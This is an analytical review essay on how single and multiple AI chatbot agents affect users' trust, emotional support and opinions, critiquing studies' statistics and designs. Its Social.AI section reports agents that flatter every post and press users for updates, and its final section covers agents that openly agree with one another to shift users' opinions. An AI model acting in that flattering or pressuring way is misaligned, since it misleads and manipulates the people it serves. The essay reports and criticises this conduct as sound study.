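The abstract reports a more impressive result, that 9 of 11 participants endorsed the chatbot as ready for use in the field. But the paper describes only five evaluation interviews. The 11 participants are everyone who took part at any stage, including the workshop experts, who met before the team finished the chatbot. The conclusion also says that interviewees wanted more refinement and rigorous testing before real deployment.

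The four-out-of-five result comes from a small sample and is probably too favorable. The project's supervisor at the company, who also co-wrote the paper, suggested whom to interview. The interviewers had built the chatbot themselves, so interviewees may have been polite.

The study measured the chatbot's accuracy and a few people's stated willingness to use it. Finding out whether they would use it at work, or act on a wrong answer, would require a trial that records behaviour. Adolfsson (2026), in *Fostering Appropriate Trust in Agentic Chatbots for Enterprise Use*, came closer to such a trial by having users of an office-management system try a chatbot live and analysing traces of what the agent did.

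### Sources can reassure people who never open them

Interviewees liked seeing sources, and one had earlier rated their trust in chatbots that cite sources at 8 or 9 out of 10. Sources justify trust if they let people catch mistakes, but people may also find them reassuring without reading them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers even when they were random. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations. Checking may have exposed the bad ones, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

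Sources and explanations help more when they make an answer's flaws explicit. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one of which was better. The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons, and in 165 when the same pairs came with truthful notes, for instance that one answer had no traceable origin. In the other 135, they still didn't favour the better answer. Some preferred the weaker one because it was clearer or more practical.

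The HR chatbot's citations are less explicit than those notes. When asked about the notice period after three years' employment, it sometimes replied "1 month" and named the right document and section. The handbook gave one month for employees and two for the employer, so someone afraid of being dismissed could have got the wrong number from an answer that cited the right section. Three interviewees asked for links to the sources, which would make such a mistake easier to catch. In the interviews, the correct information was already on the slide, but at work an employee would have to open the handbook to find it, which the chatbot is supposed to make unnecessary.

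### Does the number of agents matter if nobody sees them?

Hidden agents can affect trust by changing the answer or how long it takes, but they can't make the user feel surrounded or outnumbered. Lee and Nass's listeners responded to five voices that they could tell apart, and Asch's students knew how many people disagreed with them. If a company added a fourth hidden agent and the replies stayed the same, there would be no obvious reason for employees' trust to change.

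Telling users about the hidden work is an intermediate case, because a note that a second agent has checked the answer could reassure them even if the check changed nothing. The evidence on showing an AI's working is mixed. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), an experiment with 752 people, found that seeing an AI's reasoning made participants trust the AI too much and neglect knowledge that they had and it lacked. But in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), a study of fact-checking, trust did not depend on which decision workflow participants used, including one that showed the AI's intermediate steps, and people's general tendency to trust mattered more.

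*One Agent Too Many* (Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) compared hidden and visible agents directly, though with an older generation of voice assistants. Nineteen people used two versions of a system containing Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant and two others. In one version they chose which assistant to ask, and in the other a program put the question to all four and played the reply that best matched it. The version that hid the assistants scored 86 out of 100 for usability, against 56 for the other, and answered 71 per cent of requests correctly, against 57 per cent.

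This is good evidence that people dislike having to choose an agent, but weaker evidence of how they feel about seeing several. The program picked from finished replies, while users had to guess in advance which assistant would know the answer, and one user complained of not knowing what each could do. Users don't have to make that choice in a group chat where every agent replies. Clarke and colleagues also did not measure trust.

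People can respond socially to a single chatbot, so hiding the agents doesn't remove social presence altogether. In *Enhancing Trust in LLM Chatbots for Workplace Support*, users distrusted the chatbot because of made-up statements and privacy concerns, but they also wanted more human-like conversation. The Swedish team did not ask whether users felt a sense of social presence, so its interviews can't show how much that would add to trust based on accuracy and sources.

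An experiment could test whether presentation affects trust by giving every employee the same information, either as one reply or as a conversation between a named judge, generator and checker. If employees trusted the conversation more, the presentation would be the reason, because the answer would be no more accurate.

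## Emotional support from one AI agent or several

In *From Dyads to Groups*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether two AI agents would provide better emotional support than one. Participants discussed something that made them angry or afraid, either with one agent or with two in a group chat. Those who had two agents found the conversation more helpful and felt more connected to the agents, but did not trust them significantly more.

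Connectedness is a user's sense of being in a meaningful relationship with the agents. Users in this experiment could see both agents, unlike the hidden ones in the HR chatbot. Unlike the construction workers' three advisers, neither agent had a persona or documents that the single agent lacked. So this experiment comes closer than those two studies to showing what a second agent adds.

### Why several supporters might help more than one

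Support group theory explains why talking to a group can help more than talking to one person. Suppose Tomas is furious with his brother, who borrowed money and won't discuss it. A group may help him cognitively, because its members know different ways of handling a conflict like this. It may help him affectively, by giving him a warm setting where he feels understood. It may also help him socially, by letting him belong for a while to a small community that is on his side.

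Hu and colleagues consider the first two routes relatively uncontroversial for AI agents, which can produce suggestions and write warmly. They are less sure about the social route but give three reasons it might work. Tomas would have a tie to each agent, and the agents would respond to each other as well as to him. A second agent could confirm that his anger makes sense. And if both agents took the same view of his problem, he might feel a psychological strain that moved him towards that view.

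That last reason resembles the pressure Asch put on his students. Such pressure could help Tomas if both agents told him he isn't a bad brother for wanting his money back, but it would work just as well if both told him to stop speaking to his brother. Hu and colleagues expect people who feel more connected to accept more of what the agents write, so their theory predicts more influence as well as more comfort, although they measured only comfort.

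Members of human support groups have similar troubles and help one another, whereas an AI agent has no such troubles and needs no help from the user. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, theories about human groups may not apply to AI.

### One agent against two

For their first study, the researchers recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each to talk with one agent or two. Everyone had two conversations in random order, one about a conflict with a friend or relative that made them angry and the other about a fear related to work, money or health.

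After at least five exchanges, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the conversation had made them feel better, given them a different perspective and reduced their negative feelings. The average of these three ratings is perceived support efficacy, the user's own judgment of how much the support helped.

The agents were called Agent 1 and Agent 2 and ran on GPT-4o. Most group chats call the model once per agent, but here a single call produced both agents' messages, which the software then displayed separately. This let the researchers avoid repetitive replies. It also means that Agent 2's agreement with Agent 1 was no evidence that Agent 1 was right, which matters more when the agents give advice than when they offer sympathy.

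The researchers excluded people who finished too quickly, failed an attention check or felt more happy than angry or afraid after recalling their problem. Among the remaining 140, perceived efficacy averaged 5.388 with two agents and 4.828 with one (p = 0.006). The gap of 0.56 points is about a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings overlapped considerably.

The p-value is too low because the researchers counted two conversations with the same person as if they came from different people. Of the 140 participants, 122 provided two usable conversations and 18 provided one, for a total of 262. The statistical test had 260 degrees of freedom, which is 262 minus one for each of the two group averages, so each conversation must have counted as a separate observation. The degrees of freedom in the two later studies match the number of conversations in the same way. But someone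 who gives generous ratings will probably do so both times, so a second conversation with the same person adds less information than a conversation with a new person would.

The size of this error depends on how closely people's two ratings agree, which the paper does not report. If the correlation between the ratings were 0.5, the p-value would rise to about 0.02. Even if everyone had given the same rating both times, it would be about 0.05. The difference between one agent and two therefore looks real, though less certain than the published figure suggests.

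It is less clear that the second agent caused this. Hu and colleagues write that they held everything else constant, but their instructions allowed the two agents 600 characters per turn between them and the single agent only 300. With twice the space, two agents could offer more sympathy and suggestions. The paper doesn't report how long the replies were.

One model call wrote both messages, so this would be easy to test. Researchers could show some participants the two messages under two names and others the same words under one name, much as Lee and Nass did with their book reviews.

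### Connected, but not more trusting

Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether connectedness explained the benefit of the second agent. This method splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through some intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. It needs two estimates:

1. Participants with two agents rated their connectedness 0.585 points higher than participants with one.
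2. Among participants with the same number of agents, and similar ratings on the other possible mediators, each extra point of connectedness went with 0.597 more points of efficacy.

If the second agent raised connectedness by 0.585 points, and each of those points raised efficacy by 0.597, the indirect effect through connectedness was 0.585 × 0.597 = 0.349, or about 62 per cent of the total gap of 0.56. The remaining 0.21 came through other routes, and the part that did not go through any measured mediator was not statistically significant.

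The researchers drew 5,000 random samples from their data and repeated the calculation on each to see how uncertain the 0.349 was. The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from 0.122 to 0.598. This range excludes zero, though it should be wider for the same reason that the p-value should be higher.

The second estimate is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the number of agents but not how connected participants felt. People who feel relieved may then feel closer to whoever was there, in which case efficacy would produce connectedness and the multiplication would still give 0.349. Participants also rated efficacy before they reread the chat and rated connectedness, so the supposed cause was measured after its supposed effect. Longer replies could also have raised both ratings.

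An experiment could vary connectedness directly, for example by having the same two agents refer back to what the user told them earlier in one condition and treat each message as new in the other. If users rated the agents as more helpful when they referred back, even when the advice was equally good, connectedness would be a more convincing explanation.

Participants rated how connected they felt to *each agent*, so a higher connectedness score means they felt closer to individual agents, which isn't quite the same as feeling part of a group. Tomas could like both agents without feeling that the three of them were a community.

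Trust was another possible mediator, but having two agents made no significant difference to how trustworthy, honest and dependable participants rated the agents (p = 0.251). This doesn't prove that trust was equal, but trust was also only weakly correlated with how helpful participants found the support (about 0.28).

A second agent can increase connectedness without clearly increasing trust, and researchers can detect this by asking about the two separately. The questionnaire for the construction workers' chat could not have shown it, because it had no direct question about whether participants trusted the agents. Neither trust ratings nor connectedness ratings measure reliance, and Hu and colleagues did not record whether anyone followed the agents' advice.

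They also asked people how closely the support matched their expectations, to test whether two agents had simply surprised them. The difference was again not significant (p = 0.110).

### More agents, and agents with roles

The second study compared two, three and four agents. The third gave two agents different instructions about whether to offer emotional support, such as sympathy and encouragement, or informational support, such as advice. The table also includes an earlier pilot study, which used a different layout.

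| Study | Agents | Perceived support efficacy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, forum layout | One | 5.44 |
| | Four, with personas | 4.99 |
| Study 1 | One | 4.83 |
| | Two | 5.39 |
| Study 2 | Two | 4.91 |
| | Three | 5.33 |
| | Four | 4.92 |
| Study 3 | Two, no set roles | 4.82 |
| | Agent 1 emotional, Agent 2 informational | 5.01 |
| | Agent 1 informational, Agent 2 emotional | 4.90 |
| | Both emotional | 4.59 |
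| | Both informational | 4.30 |

In Study 2, which analysed data from 137 people, the number of agents made no significant difference (p = 0.15). Hu and colleagues conclude that adding agents beyond a small group brings little benefit, perhaps because similar agents give users more to read without adding much.

The data fit that conclusion, but they also fit others. Three agents scored 0.42 points above two, a difference most of the size of the gap between one and two agents in Study 1. With about 85 conversations per group, a third agent's true advantage could be anywhere from zero to almost a full point. The paper also doesn't give the character limits for three and four agents. If four agents had to share 600 characters, users would have seen more names without receiving more text.

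Study 3 analysed 215 people and had a p-value of 0.087, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Hu and colleagues still read this as support for their hypothesis that the mix of roles matters. Allowing for two conversations per person, with the same correlation of 0.5, would raise the p-value to about 0.2.

That test looks for any difference among the five averages. Comparing only the pairs with different roles against the pairs with the same role gives a stronger result. In the published averages, these two groups differ by about 0.5 points, with a p-value of roughly 0.01, or 0.03 after the same allowance. But the hypothesis did not specify this comparison, and choosing it after seeing the results makes a low p-value more likely. A new study with the comparison specified in advance would be worth running.

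Such a study would also need different instructions. Hu and colleagues told the two emotional agents not to give information and the two informational agents not to give emotional support, so users with matching agents went without one type of support. A single agent that offered Tomas sympathy but refused to discuss the loan might disappoint him just as much. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports on five studies of everyday support messages, in which specific, actionable guidance improved support from both humans and AI.

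Giving the two agents different roles also had little advantage over giving them none. The two agents without set roles scored 4.82, close to the mixed pairs, and users rated each of them about equally high for emotional and informational support. A designer could probably get most of the benefit by letting each agent provide both kinds of support.

Users rated individual agents higher when the two agents offered different kinds of support. An emotional agent scored about 6.1 out of 7 for emotional support when paired with an informational one, but about 5.4 when paired with another emotional agent. Informational agents likewise scored about 5.9 beside an emotional agent and 5.1 beside another informational one. Sympathy may stand out more next to practical advice, or users who were disappointed with the whole conversation may have rated everything lower.

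The mediation analysis for this study is harder to interpret than the one in Study 1. Two emotional agents scored 0.23 points lower on efficacy than the pair without roles, yet the analysis attributes a fall of 0.581 to lower connectedness. For both figures to be right, something else about the emotional pair must have raised efficacy by about 0.35. The informational pair shows the same pattern, with an overall fall of 0.52 and a fall of 0.930 through connectedness. Lower connectedness may well have contributed to both falls, but the paper doesn't explain the opposing effect.

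### The same two agents in three samples

All three studies included two agents without set roles, using the same basic instructions. They scored 5.39 in Study 1, 4.91 in Study 2 and 4.82 in Study 3. The last two scores are about the same as the 4.83 that a single agent received in Study 1, but this similarity doesn't establish that the benefit of a second agent had disappeared.

Comparing these samples can suggest that but can't establish it, because random assignment makes groups similar only within a study, and people in different studies may differ from the start. Participants in Study 2 arrived angrier than those in Study 1, with average anger of 78 out of 100 compared with 73 in the conversations about conflict, and might have been harder to console. Participants in Study 3 were no more upset than those in Study 1, so their mood on arrival can't explain their low ratings, but chance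 could explain part of the drop. A single agent might also have scored lower with these later participants, in which case two agents would still have the advantage.

The claim that two agents support people better than one rests on one experiment. Neither later study included a single-agent condition, so their results can't be used to check this claim.

In the pilot study, by contrast, the 74 participants rated a single agent as more helpful than four (p = 0.061). The pilot used a forum layout, in which each of the four agents replied in its own thread. Hu and colleagues suspect that the separate threads felt like several conversations at once instead of a group conversation. That is plausible, but the agents' invented ages, genders and occupations could also have affected the ratings, as could the use of a separate model call to write each agent's replies.

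The single agent in the pilot even scored slightly higher than the two agents in Study 1. In the paper's sample conversation, the pilot agent's first reply was about 650 characters long, more than twice the limit for the single agent in Study 1. The higher score would be expected if people mainly like longer replies, though this again compares different samples.

### Who benefited most

Hu and colleagues also used the data from Study 1 to look for differences by income. They reasoned that people with low incomes are more often lonely and may therefore be more alert to signs of connection. Among participants with household incomes below $35,000, the indirect effect through connectedness was 0.94, compared with 0.27 among everyone else.

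These figures come from few people. The paper doesn't say how many low-income participants it had, but a sample of 140 that matched the country would include about 28, since about a fifth of US households earn that little. For the higher-income group, the researchers report a 90 per cent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.53, although they use 95 per cent intervals for their other indirect effects. A 95 per cent interval here would probably include zero.

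Hu and colleagues suggest that group support may be especially valuable to people who cannot afford other help. But they used income as a proxy for social connection and did not ask participants how lonely they were or whom they could turn to. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower wellbeing. Some may have turned to a companion because they already felt bad. Still, the people who feel most connected to the agents after one conversation may not be the ones regular use would help.

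### Group chats for premenstrual symptoms and therapy

Designers can choose agents' roles more deliberately when a group chat addresses one health problem. Shixian Geng and colleagues at the University of Tokyo built one for people with premenstrual syndrome, the irritability, low mood and physical discomfort that many women have before a period. One chatbot, Rin, leads the conversation as facilitator, while two others, Hanako and Riko, act as fellow participants with similar symptoms and sometimes answer the user. The format follows motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons for changing their behaviour.

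The University of Tokyo's *Caring for Premenstrual Discomfort with "Companions"* (2025) reports on a two-month study of 63 people. Users wrote more, engaged more and explored a wider range of ways to cope in the group version than in a one-to-one chat. If Hanako, one of the AI agents in the group, mentions that she cancels plans before her period and feels guilty, a user may find it easier to admit to the same thing.

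The University of Tokyo's *生理前の不調を「仲間」とケア*, a Japanese press release about the same study, also reports that the chatbots' advice was sometimes limited and that overlapping messages could make conversations long enough to feel like a burden. The second problem gives some support to Hu and colleagues' suggestion that extra agents can give users too much to process, although the study used only three agents.

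The English release states that the system can effectively relieve physical and emotional discomfort, but it reports results about the conversations and gives no figures for symptoms. Users who write more could be moving towards coping better, or they could just have more chatbots to reply to.

Hanako and Riko also raise a problem that Agent 1 and Agent 2 do not. The Japanese release presents the chance to feel "it's not just me" as a benefit. Other people do have premenstrual syndrome, so a user is right to find this reassuring. But Hanako is a chatbot and has never had a period, so when she describes what helped her, the user is reading a suggestion presented as experience. In a human group, if something worked for another member, that is at least weak evidence that it works. The advantage the researchers see in using chatbots is that no other patient hears what the user discloses.

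*MIND* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a system for people with distorted negative thoughts, has the user give support as well as receive it. One agent invents a scene based on the user's worries, and another, the "devil", voices the user's own negative thoughts in it. A third agent explains what is wrong with those thoughts. The user then comforts the devil, which becomes less negative if the comfort is convincing, and a fourth agent plans how the story continues. Comforting the devil restores some of the giving that takes place in human support groups, although the devil is a version of the user.

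Seven mental health practitioners rated *MIND* at least as highly as counselling, conventional empathy training and a chatbot on all six measures, including emotional relief. A language model played the patient to allow automated evaluation. The relief score was the practitioners' opinion, so it is weak evidence of whether an anxious person would feel calmer.

Several agents may also feel better than one because they send shorter, more frequent messages. *Structure Matters* (2026) compares three designs of a therapy chatbot for Farsi speakers, used by 66 volunteers in total, and users found the multi-agent design the most natural. It sent about 21 messages per person, while the other two sent about 15 and 10, and its messages were roughly 230 characters long, compared with about 410 and 570. Two agents in a group chat likewise break up a long reply into shorter messages, and users may like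 that rhythm regardless of which agent each message appears to come from.

### What relief after one conversation can mean

Feeling better after a bad day is worth something even if it lasts only an evening. Participants' ratings in Hu and colleagues' study are good evidence that they felt helped at the time, but weaker evidence that their anger or fear fell. The paper reports how strong those emotions were before the conversation but not afterwards, so the evidence of improvement is participants' own judgment, made from memory.

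Emotions also fade without any support. In *Emotional Support through AI*, Meilan Hu (2026) had 279 people vent to a partner they believed was either AI-assisted or human-assisted, although AI wrote all the replies. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. Because everyone had vented, some of the fall may have come from putting the problem into words or from the passage of time. Hu's earlier experiment addressed this by comparing a chatbot with writing in a journal. Singapore Management University's *When No One's Around to Listen* reports that the chatbot reduced negative emotions but did less for loneliness and for people's sense of having support.

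Lasting wellbeing depends on what happens after the chat, such as whether Tomas calms down enough to phone his brother or just brings the next quarrel to the agents. In a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, reported by Fortune (2026), people enjoyed their personal conversations with a chatbot but became lonelier.

The sample conversation from the forum pilot shows that a user can feel better without reaching a good outcome. The user is angry with James, an acquaintance from college who has just moved to the city and has been late or rescheduled three times. The single agent first suggests an honest talk. After the user replies that James called them too strict, it suggests some distance and time with other friends. In their next message, the user wants no further contact with James, and the agent replies that it is natural to want an apology. Ending contact may be right,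 but the agent has heard only the user's side. The questionnaire measures whether the user now feels better about James, which they could truthfully report even if they had just lost a friend.

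## Social.AI, a social network where everyone else is an AI

Social.AI is an iPhone app, released in September 2024, that resembles X except that every account other than the user's own belongs to an AI agent. It surrounds each user with dozens of agents, although adding a third or fourth brought no clear gain in the emotional support experiments by Hu and colleagues. Researchers have since asked people to use the app daily for a week, long enough for some of the initial excitement to wear off.

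A new user writes a short profile and picks the types of follower she wants. Axios' *Your own private bot-world* (2024) lists supporters, fans, trolls, haters, "doomers" and the "brutally honest" among the choices. When the user posts, many agents reply at once, and if she answers one, more replies arrive. The agents don't talk to one another and there is no general feed, so she has little to read except reactions to what she wrote.

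In *I tried the "social media" app where everyone has 1 million followers*, Utterback describes greeting his new followers and asking how they were. An agent called Rex Ruckus replied that more digital chatter was "just what we needed", and Negative Ned said more noise was "just what we need". Dr. Nathan Sage welcomed him and asked which aspects of AI interested him. Utterback later posted two opposite opinions about regulating social media and judged the replies a fair spread of ideas. But two of the first four agents he quotes had made the same joke and three had written "can't wait", repetition that a user could easily miss on the first day.

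The app advertises a million followers per user. It does not need a million separate agents, because it only has to generate the replies that the user scrolls down to.

### What the app is for and who still uses it

The app's maker, Michael Sayman, is a former Facebook engineer who has described its purpose in several ways. In a launch statement quoted in TechRadar's *SocialAI makes you the most important*, he said he wanted to help people feel heard, in something like a close-knit community. He told Axios that the app is like a diary or an unsent letter, and told Utterback that people most often use it to have their views challenged. The App Store's *SocialAI* listing suggests using it for therapy, journaling or "simply feeling heard", and states that all the followers are fictional characters.

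Users need different replies to feel heard than to be challenged. If a user posts that she is about to quit her job, a kind reply will make her feel heard, but a useful challenge would be to ask how she plans to pay the rent. Sayman told Axios that most people choose debaters and contrarians over fans, though he gave no figures. PC Gamer's *I've tried the new deliberately anti-social AI-only social media app* calls Social.AI "effectively a chatbot with extra steps".

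The App Store still offered the app in May 2026, free and for adults only, but it seems neglected. According to AppGoblin's *SocialAI* page, its last update came in the month it was released. Sayman (2026), in *I was Facebook's youngest engineer at 17*, recalls that Meta took on his SocialAI team in late 2024, and he has since left Meta for the startup Whop. The app runs on models from OpenAI and others, so its replies may have changed without an app update.

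AppGoblin, a third-party app tracker, estimated in June 2026 that Social.AI had about 25,400 installs and 1,600 monthly users. About 800 of the installs were from the latest month, so up to half of the monthly users may have been newcomers trying it out.

### What the public made of the idea

Yu, Wu and Lan (2026), in *When Nobody Around Is Real*, studied the app in two parts. They first collected 971 comments about it from Reddit, Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, App Store reviews and news sites, and kept 883 after removing duplicates, unusable entries and Sayman's promotional remarks. They developed categories by reading a sample, and two people then sorted all the comments independently. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

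The coders marked 238 comments as perceived risks and only 36 as perceived social support. They marked 163 as short verdicts, 102 as technical limitations and 86 as reasons for using the app. These counts add up to 625, so at least 258 comments fell into none of the five categories.

The ratio of nearly seven to one overstates how hostile the public was. Among the short verdicts, 96 were positive and 67 negative. The largest group of risk comments (86) concerned bots taking over the internet in general rather than this app's effects on its users. Only 15 comments warned that people might lose social skills or offline contact with others.

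Many commenters also gave no sign of having used the app. Even some comments coded as support were predictions, such as that the app would be a perfect first step for people with social anxiety. The counts are therefore much better evidence of how people argued about the idea of an all-AI network than of how it feels to use one.

The technical complaints are more informative about that. One person found many instant replies overwhelming and asked for them to arrive one at a time, with a delay. Another wanted comments of different lengths, and a third wanted the agents to start conversations with each other so there would be something to browse.

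### A week among the agents

For the second part, Yu and colleagues recruited 20 people by email at a US university and by word of mouth. Thirteen were between 18 and 24. None was an experienced user of Social.AI, but all were at least slightly familiar with AI companion apps. They agreed to use Social.AI daily for seven days in return for a $10 gift card. Each morning they received a form with questions about how long they had used it, why, what they did there, how they felt and whether it had affected their day.

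Two coders then marked passages in the diaries.

| What participants described | Coded passages |
|---|---|
| Feeling supported | 24 |
| Meaningful responses | 20 |
| Feeling popular | 17 |
| Perspective diversity | 14 |
| Homogenised responses | 80 |
| Shallow emotional connection | 41 |
| Physical tiredness | 13 |
| Social pressure | 7 |
| Ethical responsibility | 7 |

These numbers count passages, not people. The study had only 20 participants, so the 80 complaints about homogenised responses could have come from all 20 complaining an average of four times each, or from ten complaining eight times each. For the smaller counts, the quotations narrow the range. Yu and colleagues quote three different people on social pressure, so the seven passages about it came from between three and seven participants.

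Counting passages also gives more weight to experiences that participants write about repeatedly. Someone may mention their delight at the first burst of replies only once, but write about a recurring annoyance every day. The share of coded passages that were negative, about two thirds, may therefore differ from the share of participants who had a bad week.

### Where the feeling of company came from

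The speed and number of replies contributed most to users' sense of social presence. One woman wrote that the replies made her feel she was not alone. A student who complained about his exams was encouraged by the positive responses. Another man was surprised to see accounts replying to a post he had made two days earlier. Yu and colleagues interpret his reaction as a sense of being constantly noticed. They see these reactions as people responding to social cues from machines, as the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) framework predicts.

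A single chatbot, however warm, can't easily make someone feel popular, because that takes attention from many others. One Social.AI participant felt "like a celebrity" when so many agents answered him. Every post on Social.AI gets that much attention, so it isn't the evidence of interest that it would be on a human network.

Yu and colleagues present the 24 passages on feeling supported as evidence of social presence. Their example in the published table is a participant who was glad that the agents "give pretty positive comments about everything", but someone could appreciate such comments without feeling that anybody was there. A short presence questionnaire each evening would have distinguished social presence from feeling supported.

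Some participants also got practical help from the agents. One planned to look up a recommended restaurant before going, and another realised he had not considered job satisfaction in thinking about his career. The study did not measure trust, and it did not record what participants did afterwards, so it can't show how much they relied on the agents.

### How the crowd gave itself away

The 80 passages on homogenised responses describe several faults. The replies appeared simultaneously, whereas people read and answer at different times. They repeated one another, sometimes word for word, and tended to agree with the user. One man noticed that every question brought a barrage of answers, but the agents never responded to each other. This left nothing to watch for participants who normally watch conversations more than they join in.

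Each of these faults suggests that the replies have a single source. Lee and Nass's listeners reported more presence when they heard five distinguishable voices, and Social.AI gives its characters distinguishable names and moods. But if thirty characters all tell a nervous student that she will do great, their names no longer make them seem distinct. This might happen because the same model answers the post thirty times, with only a line or two about personality to vary the replies. One participant suspected something similar, remarking that the bots had received "brief prompts about their personalities".

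Flattery is a separate problem from sameness, since even varied replies can all be flattering. It weakens social presence by making replies uninformative. A friend's praise for a poem means something if the friend sometimes dislikes poems. When the agents praise every post, the writer can't learn anything about a particular post from their praise, and she may conclude that nobody read it. The participant who had felt like a celebrity wrote that the agents "only agree with me", and that this took away his desire to communicate. Others liked the constant positivity, and the coders counted one such remark as feeling supported.

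The 41 passages about shallow emotional connection describe a related disappointment. A man struggling with his PhD application wanted sympathy, but most of the agents offered him "grand theories". Another noticed on the second day that the comments read as if someone had specified the emotion in advance. By the fifth day he felt sad to be talking to "an empty set of bots", and lonelier than if he had not used the app.

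Public commenters and real users had more in common than Yu and colleagues suggest when they contrast the commenters' speculative fears with the users' richer experience. Seventy-two of the comments about risks concerned illusory sociality, the paper's term for a false sense of companionship, and participants often made much the same complaint after a week on the app. Participants worried less about isolation, perhaps because they could stop at any time, whereas the commenters who feared isolation were thinking of people who wouldn't stop.

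### Tiredness, pressure and guilt

Getting so many replies made people feel popular, but it also wore them out. One man kept finding more replies when he reached the end of the list, which he called "a bit unnerving". Others skimmed the replies or lost the motivation to check them, knowing that more would come. Thirty messages from friends would be just as hard to keep up with, but a person would have more reason to read them.

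More surprisingly, some participants felt obliged to the agents. The bots kept asking one woman whether she had found inspiration or tried their suggestions, which she hated. She knew they were AI but still felt she had to think of something worth posting. Another woman didn't know what to tell the bots when they asked for updates on her first day's conversations. Yu and colleagues compare this to evaluation apprehension, the unease of having other people watch and judge you.

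Part of the pressure may have come from the study itself. Participants had agreed to use the app daily and fill in a form about it, so a woman with nothing to post on day five had a reason to feel she should, apart from the app itself. People can also feel nagged by an exercise app's reminders without seeing the app as company, so feeling pressure to post may not mean that participants saw the AIs that way.

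Guilt is harder to explain that way. The man who found the endless replies unnerving also felt bad that they "kept endlessly generating for my amusement". The would-be celebrity was uncomfortable that algorithms forced the agents to answer him and left them unable to form relationships of their own. Yu and colleagues call this a "dictator effect", because the user has absolute authority over a servile crowd. Only seven passages mention feeling responsible for the agents, so it was probably uncommon. Still, it's strange to feel guilty towards something one regards as mere output. A few people may have still felt they were dealing with someone after they stopped enjoying it. If so, a falling enjoyment score would be a poor measure of fading social presence.

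### Would better agents keep the feeling alive?

Yu and colleagues believe that participants' social expectations collapsed as they noticed that the replies were repetitive and empty. They recommend agents with conflicting worldviews and relationships with one another, debates between agents, replies that arrive gradually, and a setting for how many agents may respond. On this view, the sameness comes from the crudeness of this one app, and better agents would remove it.

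There is decent evidence that sameness mattered, since participants raised it far more often than anything else, without being asked about it. The woman who had felt less alone didn't regain interest when she chose different types of agent. Their responses were similar, and she called the day a waste of time.

The evidence that presence faded is limited because the paper gives totals for the whole week and dates only a few of its quotations. Daily counts would show whether feelings of support fell as complaints rose. Fading novelty is also a serious alternative explanation, because most new apps become less fun within days, and bored users are more likely to notice repetition they first overlooked. To separate the effect of novelty from that of the agents' sameness, researchers could give half of a new group more varied agents and follow everyone for a month or more. If both halves lost interest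 equally quickly, sameness would not be the main cause.

Current models could probably write much more varied replies than Utterback received. Some of the other improvements would take away part of the app's appeal. Replies that arrive gradually look more natural, but instant replies made people feel accompanied and popular. Agents that talk among themselves would give quieter users something to read, but would also move the user out of the central position advertised in the App Store listing. It therefore makes sense to let each user set the pace and the number of agents, as Yu and colleagues suggest.

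Better agents would probably slow the loss of presence, but this study can't show by how much. They might also make the pressure and guilt worse, since both depend on the agents seeming like real people. If a user is sad that nobody else is there, better writing wouldn't change that fact, even if it made it easier to forget for a while.

### What a week can show about attachment

Someone attached to the agents would return without being asked and would miss them if the app closed. The researchers chose newcomers so that they could observe people from their first use of the app until they either kept using it or gave it up. But they also asked everyone to use the app on all seven days, so a participant who opened it on day six may have done so only because the study required it. A message a month later asking who still used the app would have given better evidence of attachment.

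The participants had also come to the app because of a recruitment email, whereas the people most likely to become attached are those who seek it out. A few of them may be among the public commenters. One loved this imaginary network because the real ones "have always let me down". Another felt lonely on networks of real people, where nobody responded, and found the bots "pretty real". People like that might forgive a lot of repetition, or they might be hurt more when they noticed it. A sample of twenty people from around a university, most of them under 25, provides little evidence about which is more likely.

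The diaries suggest that people who, like the participants, had not sought the app out are unlikely to form attachments quickly. They are weaker evidence of whether the week helped or harmed anyone. One man felt lonelier by day five, while some participants reported more motivation to socialise in the real world. The study had no loneliness scale or comparison group, and it did not track whether the motivated participants went out and met anyone.

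## Opinion change when one, three or five agents argue

Social.AI's agents mostly agreed with their users, but Yu and colleagues did not measure whether this changed users' opinions. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured people's opinions before and after they talked with one, three or five agents that all took the same side. When the agents opposed the participants' views, three agents changed those views more than a single agent did. Five agents had no clear advantage over a single agent, and on one of the two topics the number of agents made no detectable difference.

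### The same arguments from more speakers

The team, from the National University of Singapore, recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to one, three or five agents. It reports analysing 93 people, although several of its totals add up to 94. Each person discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on public roads and whether violent video games contribute to youth violence. The agents argued for the participant's side on one topic and against it on the other. A separate host agent introduced the topics and invited everyone to speak. Participants knew that everyone else in the chat was an AI.

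The researchers wrote five arguments for each side of each topic in advance. A single agent presented all five, while the agents in a group took turns presenting them in the same order. GPT-4 added only short replies to what the participant had written.

Every participant read the same five reasons, so a difference between the groups of participants should come from who appeared to be giving them. Otherwise, a larger group of agents would probably have produced more arguments, and participants might have changed their minds because they had learned more. Hu and colleagues' emotional support experiment had this problem, because two agents could write twice as much as one.

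However, the conditions differed in more than the number of speakers. Agents in a group praised one another's points, saying things like "I couldn't agree with Cody more", and the host sometimes announced that they all agreed. The experiment therefore compares a single speaker with a group whose members openly agree. Three agents who made the same points without endorsing each other might have less influence.

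### Measuring a change of opinion

Participants answered five questions about each topic before and after the conversations, on a scale from 1 to 6 with no neutral option. The team calculated how far each person's opinion, *O*, moved towards the agents' side:

Opinion change = *O* after − *O* before, if the agents supported the statement

Opinion change = *O* before − *O* after, if the agents opposed it

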